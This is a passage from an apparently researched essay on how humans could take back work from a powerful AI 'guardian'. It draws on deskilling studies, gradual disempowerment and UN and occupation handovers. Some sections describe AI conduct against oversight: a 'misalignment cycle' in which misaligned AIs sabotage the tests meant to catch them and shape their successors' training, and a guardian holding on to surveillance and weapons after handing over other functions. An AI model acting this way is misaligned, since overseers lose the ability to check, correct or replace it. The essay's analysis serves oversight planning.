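People can come to depend on a guardian in at least four ways, and each needs its own test.

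| What people lack | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Investigators can no longer find a hidden data centre from electricity records | Give them the same kind of test without help every few years and compare the scores |
| A working institution | An agency has a budget and legal powers, but its staff sign whatever the guardian drafts | Count how many of its last hundred decisions the staff drafted, and plant flawed proposals to see whether they object |
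| Infrastructure they can run | The interception network has no controls that a person could use | Ask a human crew to run one station for a month and repair a fault |
| The wish to govern | Few qualified people want the job | Track applications for posts, turnout in votes about the guardian, and the agency's funding |

Dependence on the guardian's infrastructure is the easiest problem to overlook, because it can begin on the first day, before people have lost any skills. Whether people want to govern is the hardest thing to measure. A poll would be easy to run but could mislead, because most people would probably agree that humans should govern themselves, including many who would never apply to do the work.

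People can depend on an AI without having lost power to it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people who delegate may keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. They count disempowerment as permanent only once no realistic way back remains. The tests in the table partly check whether the way back is realistic, since a legal right to replace the guardian is of little use if nobody can do its work.

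### Why reviewing decisions isn't enough practice

The forum post on civilisational handoff advised humans to keep their decision-making institutions, and expected people to stay busy advising the AIs and commenting on their plans. A reader replied that this wouldn't be enough. The argument can be laid out as follows:

1. Reviewing a proposal exercises judgment about someone else's solution.
2. It doesn't exercise the ability to come up with the options, choose between them under pressure and carry out the decision.
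3. People can judge difficult work because they have done similar work themselves.
4. So reviewers who never do the work use up their competence without replacing it.

Suppose a council reviews the guardian's plans for stopping a hidden AI project. The guardian offers three options, and a member correctly points out that the second would start a war. That review is useful, but the guardian noticed the project, worked out who was behind it and thought of the options. The council's members could review plans for twenty years and still not know how to start doing that work themselves if the guardian were gone.

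The reader added that people hand over the most demanding decisions first, which are the ones that taught them judgment. Their reviews can still sound competent long after they have lost the ability to do the work. If the AI performs well, nothing exposes the loss, and paying humans to duplicate its work looks wasteful.

The third premise is too strong as a general rule, since many good film critics have never made a film. But a critic can watch the finished film, whereas a council has to judge the guardian's plan before anyone knows how it will turn out, and a plan that works may have no visible result. The council's task is closer to judging a film from its script, where experience of making films probably matters more.

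The loss of skill could be large. If a skill fades by 5% a year without practice, about 36% of it is left after 20 years. If 5% of the experienced staff also leave each year, and their replacements never learn the work, the agency has about 13% of its original skill after the same period. These rates are invented, and real forgetting probably starts faster and then slows down. The exact rate hardly matters over Goertzel's 200 years, because with careers of about 40 years, everyone who had done the work would retire within about 40 years, and nobody alive at the end would ever have done it.

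### What studies of automation have found

The worry is much older than modern AI. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, discusses industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a human operator takes over if something goes wrong. Operators who only watch lose their skill, so even an experienced one may become inexperienced. They also have to take over when the process is behaving strangely and they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills.

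A committee would also find it hard to watch a guardian for decades. Even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. Bainbridge also asks how an operator can tell when a computer's decisions are wrong if engineers installed it because it makes better decisions than the operator.

Studies of airline pilots support part of this. In *Flying the needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann had 126 pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested sixteen airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their hand-flying skills were rusty but mostly intact. The pilots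 had more trouble keeping track of the plane's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments, which are the kinds of task that would make up most of a guardian's work.

The best-known medical evidence comes from a Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). It covered 19 experienced doctors at four clinics that introduced an AI to help spot growths in the bowel but used it only on some days. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 that the same doctors performed without it in the three months afterwards. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

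The decline may have a cause other than lost skill. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the AI researcher Venet Osmani said that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the AI arrived, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. He also doubted that doctors with an average of over 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. Even with the AI switched on, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before the AI was introduced. A general decline caused by busier clinics would explain this about as well as lost skill would.

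A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used an AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before using the AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors did better with the AI, but after adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change from before they used it to after they stopped.

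The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off after doctors stop using the AI. The Norwegian trial also ignored polyps under 5 mm, which a less attentive doctor might be more likely to miss. If the problem is attention rather than skill, that is fairly good news for people taking over from a guardian, because attention can recover quickly. But these doctors had used the AI only for months, and they had all learned the job without it.

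Experiments on learning are more relevant to people who never had the skill. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of fraction problems. They randomly assigned some of them an AI assistant, then took it away without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used the AI solved 57% and the others solved 74%. This gap overstated the effect, because the researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and the AI had helped some weak participants avoid exclusion. A second experiment, with 667 people, corrected for this by testing everyone beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%.

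How people used the AI seemed to matter a lot. In the second experiment, those who mostly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the problems without it, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had it. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the comparison doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the lower score. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification (2026)* describes a similar pattern in high-school mathematics, where unrestricted AI help hurt students' later work but a tutor designed to support their learning largely avoided the harm. The paper adds that such experiments haven't shown that the loss lasts.

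In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. People who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and predictions based on their assisted scores were too high. Forty years of successful joint operations with a guardian could similarly make a human agency look much readier to take over than it was.

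### From people to institutions

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation (2026)* finds that AI's effects on what people can do alone range from clearly negative to clearly positive, and seem to depend on who does the thinking. This is good evidence for the direction of the effect under a guardian that does all the thinking, but almost none for its size, because nobody has run an experiment lasting decades.

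Institutions can also retain knowledge that their members forget. They write manuals, hire specialists and train recruits, so an agency could stay competent even if most of its staff had never run an investigation, as long as a few kept practising and teaching. But an institution can lose a skill completely when the few people who have it retire.

The United States once lost the ability to make a material code-named Fogbank, which it used in its nuclear warheads. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that the government had made Fogbank in the 1980s, kept few records of the process and then lost nearly all the staff who understood it. When the government needed more, engineers had to work out the process again. They eventually learned that the original material had depended on an impurity its makers hadn't known was important, so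 even complete records of what those makers knew wouldn't have been enough. The engineers succeeded, but they had old samples to study and several years to work, while an agency facing a new superintelligence project might have no working example and much less time.

People may also stop learning a job before an AI has taken it over, because they have less reason to train for work they expect the AI to do. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this anticipatory disinvestment, and it makes people more dependent on the AI. A guardian with a thirty-year term would discourage training from its first day, because a twenty-year-old who trained to replace it would be fifty before they could start the job.

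### Institutions that no longer need people

The main concern of Kulveit and colleagues is a larger problem, that AI could remove one of the reasons economies and governments serve people fairly well. They argue that people are served well partly because they vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need them to function. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. If AIs do the work, fund the state and staff the police, that reason largely disappears, and votes may not be enough to replace it. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue, which have less need to listen to their citizens.

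This can happen without an AI seizing power. Companies replace workers because AI is cheaper, and governments do the same because their rivals have. The paper predicts that the effects will reinforce each other. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and gives the money to people who have lost their jobs, those people are better off but now depend on a government that no longer needs them.

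A guardian could allow all this without breaking its mandate. It might stop every superintelligence project for fifty years while ordinary AIs took over most of the economy and the civil service. When its term ended, the human institutions that were supposed to replace it might be staffed almost entirely by AIs. An agency with a human director whose investigators, analysts and lawyers are all AIs could perhaps do the guardian's job very well, but power would have passed from one AI to several others instead of returning to people.

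*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes the sociological criticism that the theory of Kulveit and colleagues leaves out resistance. They describe feedback that makes the problem worse and very little that would slow it down, as though people would watch themselves lose power and do nothing. Jedlička expects people to organise, fight over AI and change course, possibly well before the technology arrives. Some people clearly want to keep doing the work. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the plant to manual control.

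The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises a different objection. It argues that a gradual problem gives people time to respond, that they will understand it better once it has begun, and that they can use AI to help deal with it. It also argues that aligned AIs could be more capable and better motivated than human leaders, so not handing over control to them might be a grave mistake.

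In a related debate, one of the theory's defenders compared humans to the British monarch. The tax office still collects money in his name, but he has little say in how it is spent. A critic replied that kings didn't lose their power quietly, and that Charles I and Louis XVI were executed. This history suggests that a group with real power rarely gives it all up without a fight, but people who have already stopped doing the work may not have enough power left to fight.

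Jedlička's objection seems right about the early years, when millions of people would still have jobs to defend. The argument for responding later is weaker under a guardian, because its good performance would hide the loss that people needed to notice. To detect that loss, they could track some of the measures that Kulveit and colleagues suggest, such as AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major company decisions that AIs make. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest limits on AI's role, but expect them to be mostly stopgaps, because companies and countries that ignored them would gain an advantage.

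### The case that dependence is harmless

Most people already depend on things they couldn't replace. Hardly anyone can make an antibiotic or repair a power station, and few city dwellers could grow enough food to live on. People accept this dependence because specialising makes them richer and safer, and a guardian could be seen as one more specialist.

Depending on a skill you lack is safe partly because somebody else has it. If one drug company fails, others know how to make antibiotics. By default, a guardian would have no human competitors, and all its knowledge could leave with it. The case for accepting this dependence is stronger if the guardian hands over to another AI, or to humans helped by weaker AIs that they already know how to control. A pilot doesn't need to navigate by the stars as long as the navigation computer works. But people would then depend on those weaker AIs, and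 would need good reason to think the AIs could cope without the guardian.

A protected period might also make people more capable. If the guardian prevented catastrophes and other AIs provided medicine and patient teaching, people could live longer and spend decades learning things they have no time for now. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better on their own than doctors who had trained without it, although it covered only six doctors.

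Go provides larger-scale evidence. Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021, and found in a 2023 study that the players made better decisions after AI had surpassed them. So being worse than an AI doesn't necessarily make people give up or stop improving. But Go players study the AI's moves and then play other humans without help. If AIs had replaced them in tournaments and they had only watched, they might well have become worse. A guardian could therefore leave people more capable, but probably only if somebody arranged for them to keep doing the work.

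### Keeping people able to do the work

The cheapest remedy is drills. If an agency loses 5% of its skill each year but annual drills restore a fifth of whatever is missing, its skill settles at 80% of the original level. (These numbers are invented too.) Staff should start each drill with only raw records and no assurance that there is anything to find. If the guardian instead gives them a file on a suspicious data centre, they practise reviewing evidence but not detecting suspicious sites themselves.

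Drills are good at preserving skills that people already understand, but less good at preparing them for surprises, because nobody can simulate a danger that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge recommended teaching operators general strategies for this reason, and said it was ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. Drills also do little to make people want to govern, since few ambitious people want to spend their careers practicing.

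Reserving some real duties for humans would help more with both. They could handle a few cases from start to finish, including some difficult ones, with the guardian ready to step in. In a published letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) similarly recommended that hospitals schedule regular periods of work with the AI switched off and keep separate records of how doctors perform with and without it.

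The drawback is that people make mistakes. Suppose there are thirty cases a year and humans handle three of them. If they miss one in twenty, and the guardian catches 99% of what they miss, a project would get through about once in 670 years. That risk seems acceptable, but three cases a year would give staff little practice. With 400 staff and teams of twenty, each person would work on a real case about once every seven years and would need drills in between.

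A parallel institution would be a human agency that works on every case with its own sensors and staff, and does not see the guardian's conclusions until it has reached its own. This would address the most kinds of dependence at once, because the agency would need skill, equipment and working management. Its record would also show where humans fall short.

Money probably isn't the main obstacle. An agency with 20,000 staff, at $250,000 each, would cost $5 billion a year before equipment, which is less than 0.01% of the world's output. But parliaments would have to keep funding it for decades, even if it never found anything the guardian had missed. Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. A treaty could protect the agency's budget, for example by making the guardian's renewal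 depend on the agency being funded.

Switching the guardian off for set periods would give people the most realistic practice, but it would also be by far the most dangerous kind. If an unguarded world has a 5% yearly chance of catastrophe, and the human agency prevents nothing, one month a year without the guardian adds up to a 19% chance of catastrophe in those months over fifty years. If the yearly chance is only 0.1%, the fifty-year chance is about 0.4%. The people deciding whether to try this wouldn't know which figure was right, and anyone planning a forbidden project would wait until the guardian was off.

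Withdrawing the guardian from one kind of work at a time would be safer. People could start with engineered diseases, for example, since they have long experience of tracking epidemics and a mistake there may leave time to recover. They could leave superintelligence until last. Even a short absence from the easier work would show whether the agency could run its own equipment and whether people came to do the work.

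People can practise tracking chips, finding hidden data centres and stopping a project before it builds a superintelligence. This may be the only part of the guardian's job that unaided humans could ever do. None of these remedies would let them practise against a hostile superintelligence, because building one for the exercise would be the disaster they were training to prevent. If they missed a project and it produced a superintelligence, they would probably need another AI to deal with it, however well they had kept up their skills.

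## Carrying out the transfer

Suppose an independent judge has ruled that humanity is ready, and the guardian is willing to step down. The guardian could give up its authority almost immediately, but someone would have to take over its work right away, which requires transferring five things.

| What changes hands | What it includes | How to check that it has moved |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | The authority to open a case, intervene or leave a project alone | Humans have overruled the guardian's advice, and nothing undid their decision |
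| Means of enforcement | Robots, weapons, and the codes that control them | The equipment obeys the receiver and ignores the guardian |
| Surveillance data | Live feeds and decades of archives | The receiver can search them unaided, and the guardian no longer can |
| Technical knowledge | How detection works, and what past projects tried | A human team solves an old case from the raw records |
| The power to restart the guardian | Stored copies and the machines that could run them | Inspectors have accounted for every copy |

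People could easily transfer some of these and forget others. An agency that had the robots without the technical knowledge could stop a forbidden project but would not know where to look for one. The power to restart the guardian is probably the easiest to overlook. If one working copy survived in a data centre, whoever controlled it might be able to undo the whole transfer.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper about robots, recommends recording who or what was in control, when that changed, what information supported the change, and whether the recipient actually took over. Without such a record, each side may expect the other to act. For example, the guardian might notice a suspicious chip order in its last week and leave it to the human agency, while the agency assumes the guardian has dealt with anything important.

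A careful transfer is slow. In 2012, as a United Nations mission prepared to leave Timor-Leste, its staff reviewed its work one activity at a time. The mission's head, Ameerah Haq, said in UN News' *Drawing down* that they asked whether the government could take over each one, whether that meant creating a post, and whether there would be a budget for the post every year. They also made plans for the equipment. After an earlier mission withdrew in 2002, many UN vehicles had ended up in what Haq called "a graveyard of cars".

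The same questions would be harder to answer for a guardian with broad responsibilities. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation may keep the authority to shut an AI down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. Goertzel's Nanny, which would also help supply the world's food and medicine, could leave people in that position.

### Four receivers on the first day

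Existing states have courts, police and long experience of governing, but they would have to divide up a system that worked as a whole. If most of the interception equipment were in three countries, those three might keep it. A government would also be likely to make the mistake of restarting its own superintelligence project on the first day, because it would expect its rivals to do the same and the guardian would no longer be there to stop any of them.

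A new world body could keep the system undivided, but its members might disagree about the first case and do nothing, or its director might refuse to take orders from them. Rost warns that a single AI at the top of a system of government creates a single point of failure. A single human agency could have the same weakness, though it would be easier to understand and replace than a superintelligence.

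A successor AI could do the work competently from the start, and people might not notice if it was misaligned. Pistillo and colleagues describe a "misalignment cycle", in which misaligned AIs influence the training of their successors and sabotage the tests that should catch the problem. Each generation is then more capable than its predecessor and inherits its faults. The researchers report that people at the leading AI companies already review less than 0.01% of what their internal AI agents do. If the old guardian had helped to design or examine the new one, a flaw in the old guardian's values could outlast its term.

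If nobody takes over, there is no new ruler to worry about, but there is also nobody to stop the next dangerous project. Having no successor makes sense only if the danger has passed. Even then, somebody has to destroy or lock up the equipment first, or whoever reaches it will control it.

States could reduce these risks by sharing the job, with a world body running detection and several governments controlling enforcement. This would be slower than a successor AI and might be too slow for some projects. But people would have a better chance of changing it if it turned out badly.

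### East Timor, 1999 to 2002

In August 1999, 78.5% of East Timorese voters rejected autonomy within Indonesia, which opened the way to independence. Violence followed, and the Indonesian army, police and administrators left. The United Nations' *East Timor* reports that Indonesia, Portugal and the UN agreed that the territory needed temporary measures to fill the gap. On 25 October the Security Council created a transitional administration, UNTAET, which held all legislative, executive and judicial authority. Its head was Sergio Vieira de Mello, a Brazilian diplomat.

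Vieira de Mello passed authority to the Timorese in stages. In 2000 UNTAET set up a cabinet of four Timorese and four non-Timorese members, but he kept full decision-making powers, as Green Left's *East Timor* (2000) reported. After elections in 2001, a Timorese government under Mari Alkatiri took over making policy and supervised the new civil service. Vieira de Mello said executive power was in Timorese hands, but UN News' *East Timor swears in new transitional government* (2001) noted that he kept ultimate executive and legislative authority. Both descriptions could be accurate, since the ministers made the decisions and he could overrule them.

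East Timor became independent on 20 May 2002. Smaller UN missions stayed on, the last with a mandate until May 2006. According to Pacific Forum, the World Bank called the country a success story in nation-building in 2005.

In spring 2006, a dispute over the dismissal of soldiers grew into fighting between the army and the police, and then into gang warfare in the capital. The Foreign Service Journal (2006) reports that more than a tenth of Timor-Leste's one million people fled their homes, the government collapsed, and the speed of the decline surprised UN officials. Australian troops returned to help restore order, and the UN sent a new mission, UNMIT, which took charge of policing and stayed until December 2012.

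Writers disagree about who was to blame. Jarat Chopra, who had run UNTAET's district administration, criticised the UN in *Building State Failure in East Timor* (2002) for ruling like a colonial governor and leaving local people out. *UNTAET with Hindsight* quotes his warning that peace would now depend on "the discipline of party leaders, village chiefs and ordinary people", because there was so little of a functioning state. *Situational Ignorance* treats the failure of the police and army as evidence against the UN's efforts to prepare them. The Centre for International Governance Innovation's *Security Sector Reform Monitor* (2009) blames the Timorese government's mismanagement of both forces.

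These explanations are compatible, because a government can mismanage forces that were weak when it received them. A longer UN administration might not have helped. International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, argues that a long stay was never an option. Timorese leaders were impatient to govern, member states wanted to spend the money elsewhere, and growing local resistance would have made UNTAET less effective over time.

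The four-year delay before the failure in this case is worrying for a guardian. The political institutions had taken over on schedule, and anyone who checked a year after independence could have concluded that the transfer had worked. The failure came later, in the forces that were supposed to protect those institutions.

### Occupied Japan, 1945 to 1952

Japan surrendered in August 1945 with its parliament, cabinet and civil service intact. *America's Role in Nation-Building* (Dobbins, McGinn and colleagues, 2003) compares the American occupation with six other cases. The Americans had few people who knew both Japanese and the technical work, so they kept the existing government and supervised it. General Douglas MacArthur, who ran the occupation, employed only about 3,500 people at the peak, about a quarter of whom worked directly on the reforms.

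In the early months, MacArthur's headquarters sent broad written orders. Japanese officials worked out the details and parliament debated them, but the headquarters could intervene if it disliked the result. Japan held an election in April 1946. From mid-1947 MacArthur encouraged the government to resume its normal powers in domestic affairs, apart from the economy. Japan regained its sovereignty in April 1952, though American forces kept their bases.

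| | East Timor | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Officials at the start | Indonesian administrators had left | Civil service intact |
| Who ran daily administration | The UN, with growing Timorese participation | Japanese officials, under American supervision |
| Time until sovereignty | About two and a half years | Nearly seven years |
| Foreign forces afterwards | Shrinking UN missions, then a return in 2006 | American bases under a security treaty |

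Dobbins and colleagues give two main reasons why Japan's transformation was relatively quick and easy: the Americans used existing institutions, and one country, in effect one man, held the authority. The concentration of authority doesn't explain much of the contrast with East Timor, where Vieira de Mello also had the final say. A more likely explanation is Japan's civil service, which had run the country before the occupation and continued to run it.

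Japan had other advantages. The Association for Asian Studies notes that Japanese conservatives cooperated partly because they were angry at the militarists and feared that the Soviet Union and local radicals might demand even more. American military orders during the Korean War were worth nearly $800 million a year in 1951 and 1952, and the United States promised to protect the country.

Relying on the old officials also had drawbacks. A purge removed about 210,000 people from public life, but only 1,809 of them were bureaucrats, and the bureaucracy was stronger than ever after the occupation. *America's Role in Nation-Building* concludes that leaving economic reforms to local elites can greatly weaken them. For instance, the occupiers broke up the big family-owned business groups, but many firms formed looser groups around a shared bank.

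These transfers differ from an AI guardian's in at least three ways. MacArthur needed Japanese officials because he was short of staff, whereas a guardian could probably run everything itself, so its builders would have to make it leave work to humans. Japan's officials were also returning to work they knew, but nobody has ever policed superintelligences. Finally, stronger countries could send troops when East Timor's transfer failed, whereas the only stronger outsider able to step in after a guardian's failed transfer might be the guardian itself.

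### One function at a time

The guardian could hand over its work one function at a time, in the same order that would suit practice, starting with engineered diseases and ending with superintelligence. People could then use what they learned early on in the later stages.

Timor-Leste's police took back their work in a similar order after the crisis, but district by district. A US diplomatic cable published in Scoop's *Cablegate* lists four conditions for each district's police. They had to be able to respond to local security problems, have at least 80% of eligible officers certified as proficient, have basic equipment and logistics, and show stable command and local acceptance. Three of the thirteen districts, all especially low-risk, qualified between May and October 2009.

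In December, International Crisis Group's *Handing Back Responsibility to Timor-Leste's Police* (2009) urged the UN to hand over the rest of its policing responsibilities as soon as possible. It found the assessments bureaucratic and somewhat unreal, because the Timorese police had long been operating under their own command. The UN finished the handover in less than two years.

A guardian's partial transfer could stall for longer, as Bosnia's has, because the last function is the one the holder has most reason to keep. When Japan became sovereign in 1952, the United States kept control of Okinawa, a strategically useful island chain, for another twenty years. Likewise, a guardian that had handed over nine functions out of ten might keep the worldwide surveillance and the weapons because it needed both for the tenth, which would leave humans with very little power even though they did most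 of the work.

Each function could have its own deadline, after which the guardian's authority over it would lapse by default. Humans could also take over every function in one region first, so that they start learning the hardest work early. That would be more dangerous than starting with work on diseases, because a superintelligence built in the trial region wouldn't stay there.

### Trials with the guardian watching

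In a trial period, humans would make every decision and the guardian would only watch, unless a catastrophe was about to happen. The UN used a version of this when it handed over policing in Timor-Leste. UNMIT's *Police*, a leaflet for the public, said UN officers would stay in every district, in the same numbers, to monitor and advise, and could take back law enforcement if necessary. UN News' *Timorese force assumes full policing duties from UN mission* reported that crime had not risen in the districts and units already handed over.

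That was encouraging, but it showed how the Timorese police performed with UN officers beside them. A trial in which the guardian can still step in doesn't test how people will manage after it leaves, partly because enemies may stay quiet while it is watching.

Afghanistan provides unusually detailed evidence of how much this can matter. Between 2011 and 2014, NATO transferred responsibility for security to Afghan forces in five groups of districts, then withdrew most of its troops. *Security Transitions* (Fetzer, Souza and colleagues, 2021) combined military records of attacks with surveys of about 370,000 people. It compared districts that had been transferred with districts that had not, before and after each transfer. After the Afghans took charge, violence fell and people thought better of their local forces, but violence surged when the foreign troops left. To separate the effect of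 the troops leaving from the choice of which bases to close first, the study used each district's distance from the airports that could fly heavy equipment out.

They think the best explanation is that the Taliban were "lying low". In a simplified version of their model, applied to a guardian and using invented numbers, people think there is a 30% chance that a strong hidden rival exists, and that keeping the guardian for another term would do half as much harm as an attack by that rival. If the rival attacks during the trial, people know it exists and keep the guardian. If the trial is quiet, the expected harm from letting the guardian go is 30% of the harm from an attack, which is less than the 50% from keeping it, so they let it go. A strong rival therefore does better by waiting, as long as it cares more about the years after the trial than about the trial itself. Since the trial is quiet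 whether or not the rival exists, people can't learn from a quiet trial whether it does.

A trial should therefore measure what rivals could do, for example by counting missing chips and engineers, rather than how often they try. The guardian could also keep a sealed log of what it would have done in each case. At the end, people could open the log and compare it with what the humans did. If the guardian filled it in honestly, this would show where the agency was slow or careless.

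### A guardian that can come back

If the receiver fails, the obvious remedy is to let the guardian return. A clause allowing this would make people less afraid to end the guardianship, so they might end it sooner. But a return can last a long time. The foreign forces that came back to East Timor in 2006 stayed for more than six years.

The deeper objection is that the guardian would still dominate people in the sense Pettit (2024) describes in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*. Pettit imagines someone choosing between several open doors, with a doorkeeper who could shut any of them at will. Even if the doorkeeper never shuts one, the person gets through only because the doorkeeper allows it. Pettit calls this standby control and considers it a loss of freedom even when the doorkeeper is kind.

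A retired guardian with the power to return would be a doorkeeper of this sort. A parliament might want to permit a kind of AI research that the guardian used to forbid, but vote against it because members feared how the guardian might react, in which case the guardian would have decided the vote without doing anything.

A return clause might be able to avoid this. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), Pettit allows that social norms, or the threat of ostracism, can sometimes restrain the powerful well enough without a law. Ostracism seems unlikely to restrain a superintelligence. But if the guardian were switched off and only humans could restart it, it would have no power to interfere at will. This depends on whether humans can actually keep it switched off. As Rost says of human overrides, a formal mechanism isn't enough if people lack the practical capacity to use it.

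The people with the keys would then have the standby power. Suppose seven governments each hold a key, any five can restart the guardian, and each decides independently. If each has a 90% chance of agreeing to a justified restart, the restart succeeds 97% of the time. If each has a 20% chance of agreeing to an unjustified one, it succeeds about 0.5% of the time. These figures are far too optimistic if the governments vote as a bloc, since the chance of an unjustified restart could then be as high as 20%. Any three governments could also block a justified restart, and one of them could be the government whose secret project was the reason for it.

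A stored guardian also goes out of date. After fifteen years in storage, it might be weaker than the AI it was supposed to stop. Keeping it up to date would mean continuing to improve a very powerful AI that people had decided they no longer needed.

### The weak interval

Protection will probably be weakest soon after the guardian leaves, while the receiver is still learning, and rivals will know this. Suppose a forbidden project needs six months to build a superintelligence after it becomes detectable. The guardian could stop it within one month. The human agency that takes over needs nine months at first, and half a month less with each month of practice. Any project that became detectable in the agency's first six months would succeed.

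One remedy is for the guardian and the agency to work side by side for those six months, though the agency may learn more slowly while the guardian is there. Another is to announce only that the guardian will leave at a random time within a two-year window. Rivals would then have to keep their people and equipment ready for up to two years, which is expensive and gives investigators more time to notice them. Hiding the date wouldn't help much against a rival that could wait until it was sure the guardian had gone.

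Governments could also make the agency's job easier by shutting down the world's largest data centres for its first year. This would be very costly, but governments might agree to it more easily than to a permanent shutdown, and inspectors could check compliance by monitoring electricity use.

It would be a mistake to promise in advance that the transfer is final. Fetzer and colleagues note that political leaders repeatedly called the Afghan transition "irreversible", which made it politically harder to stop when the evidence changed. The last American troops left in August 2021, and the Taliban took Kabul that month.

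### Who inherits the apparatus

A surveillance system that can find a hidden data centre can probably also find a hidden printing press or an opposition leader, so whoever inherits it could use it to rule. Pettit raises the general problem that a state strong enough to protect its citizens from one another is likely to be strong enough to dominate them. Human rulers may also have motives that the guardian lacked, such as money, revenge or another term in office.

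The most direct solution is to dismantle the apparatus, as the Allies did in Japan. In October 1945 they ordered Japan to abolish the police force that had enforced limits on speech and thought, and they barred its members from other public offices. By the end of that year the armed forces no longer existed. The Allies later split the national police into local forces, against the Japanese government's wishes.

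The danger returned in 1950, when the Korean War began and the United States moved all but one division of its occupation troops to Korea. Japan had no force of its own that could deal with large-scale unrest, so MacArthur, who had strongly supported disarmament, had to oversee the creation of a National Police Reserve of up to 75,000 men. The police became a centralised force again at the end of the occupation. Dismantling these forces had been less dangerous and less permanent than it might have seemed in 1945, but Japan had former soldiers to recruit and American protection in the meantime.

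Whether to dismantle a guardian's apparatus depends largely on how quickly people could rebuild it. In a hypothetical case, keeping it carries a 0.5% chance each year that someone uses it to seize power, while dismantling it carries a 1% chance each year that the danger returns.

| Choice | Chance of disaster over 50 years |
|---|---|
| Keep the apparatus | 22% |
| Dismantle it, with a 30% chance of rebuilding too late | 14% |
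| Dismantle it, with an 80% chance of rebuilding too late | 33% |

The example favors keeping the apparatus, because it assumes that the apparatus always works. With these numbers, dismantling is better if the chance of rebuilding too late is below 50%. The chance may well be that low for engineered diseases, since health agencies could keep much of the necessary equipment. That is much more doubtful for superintelligence, because people might have only a few months to rebuild.

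Governments could keep the systems that track chips and inspect large data centres, divide the enforcement equipment so that no single country could use it alone, and delete the archives of private conversations. Of these, the archives would be the most useful to a dictator. But they might also become the only way to find people building dangerous AI, as better algorithms make it possible to build it with fewer chips.
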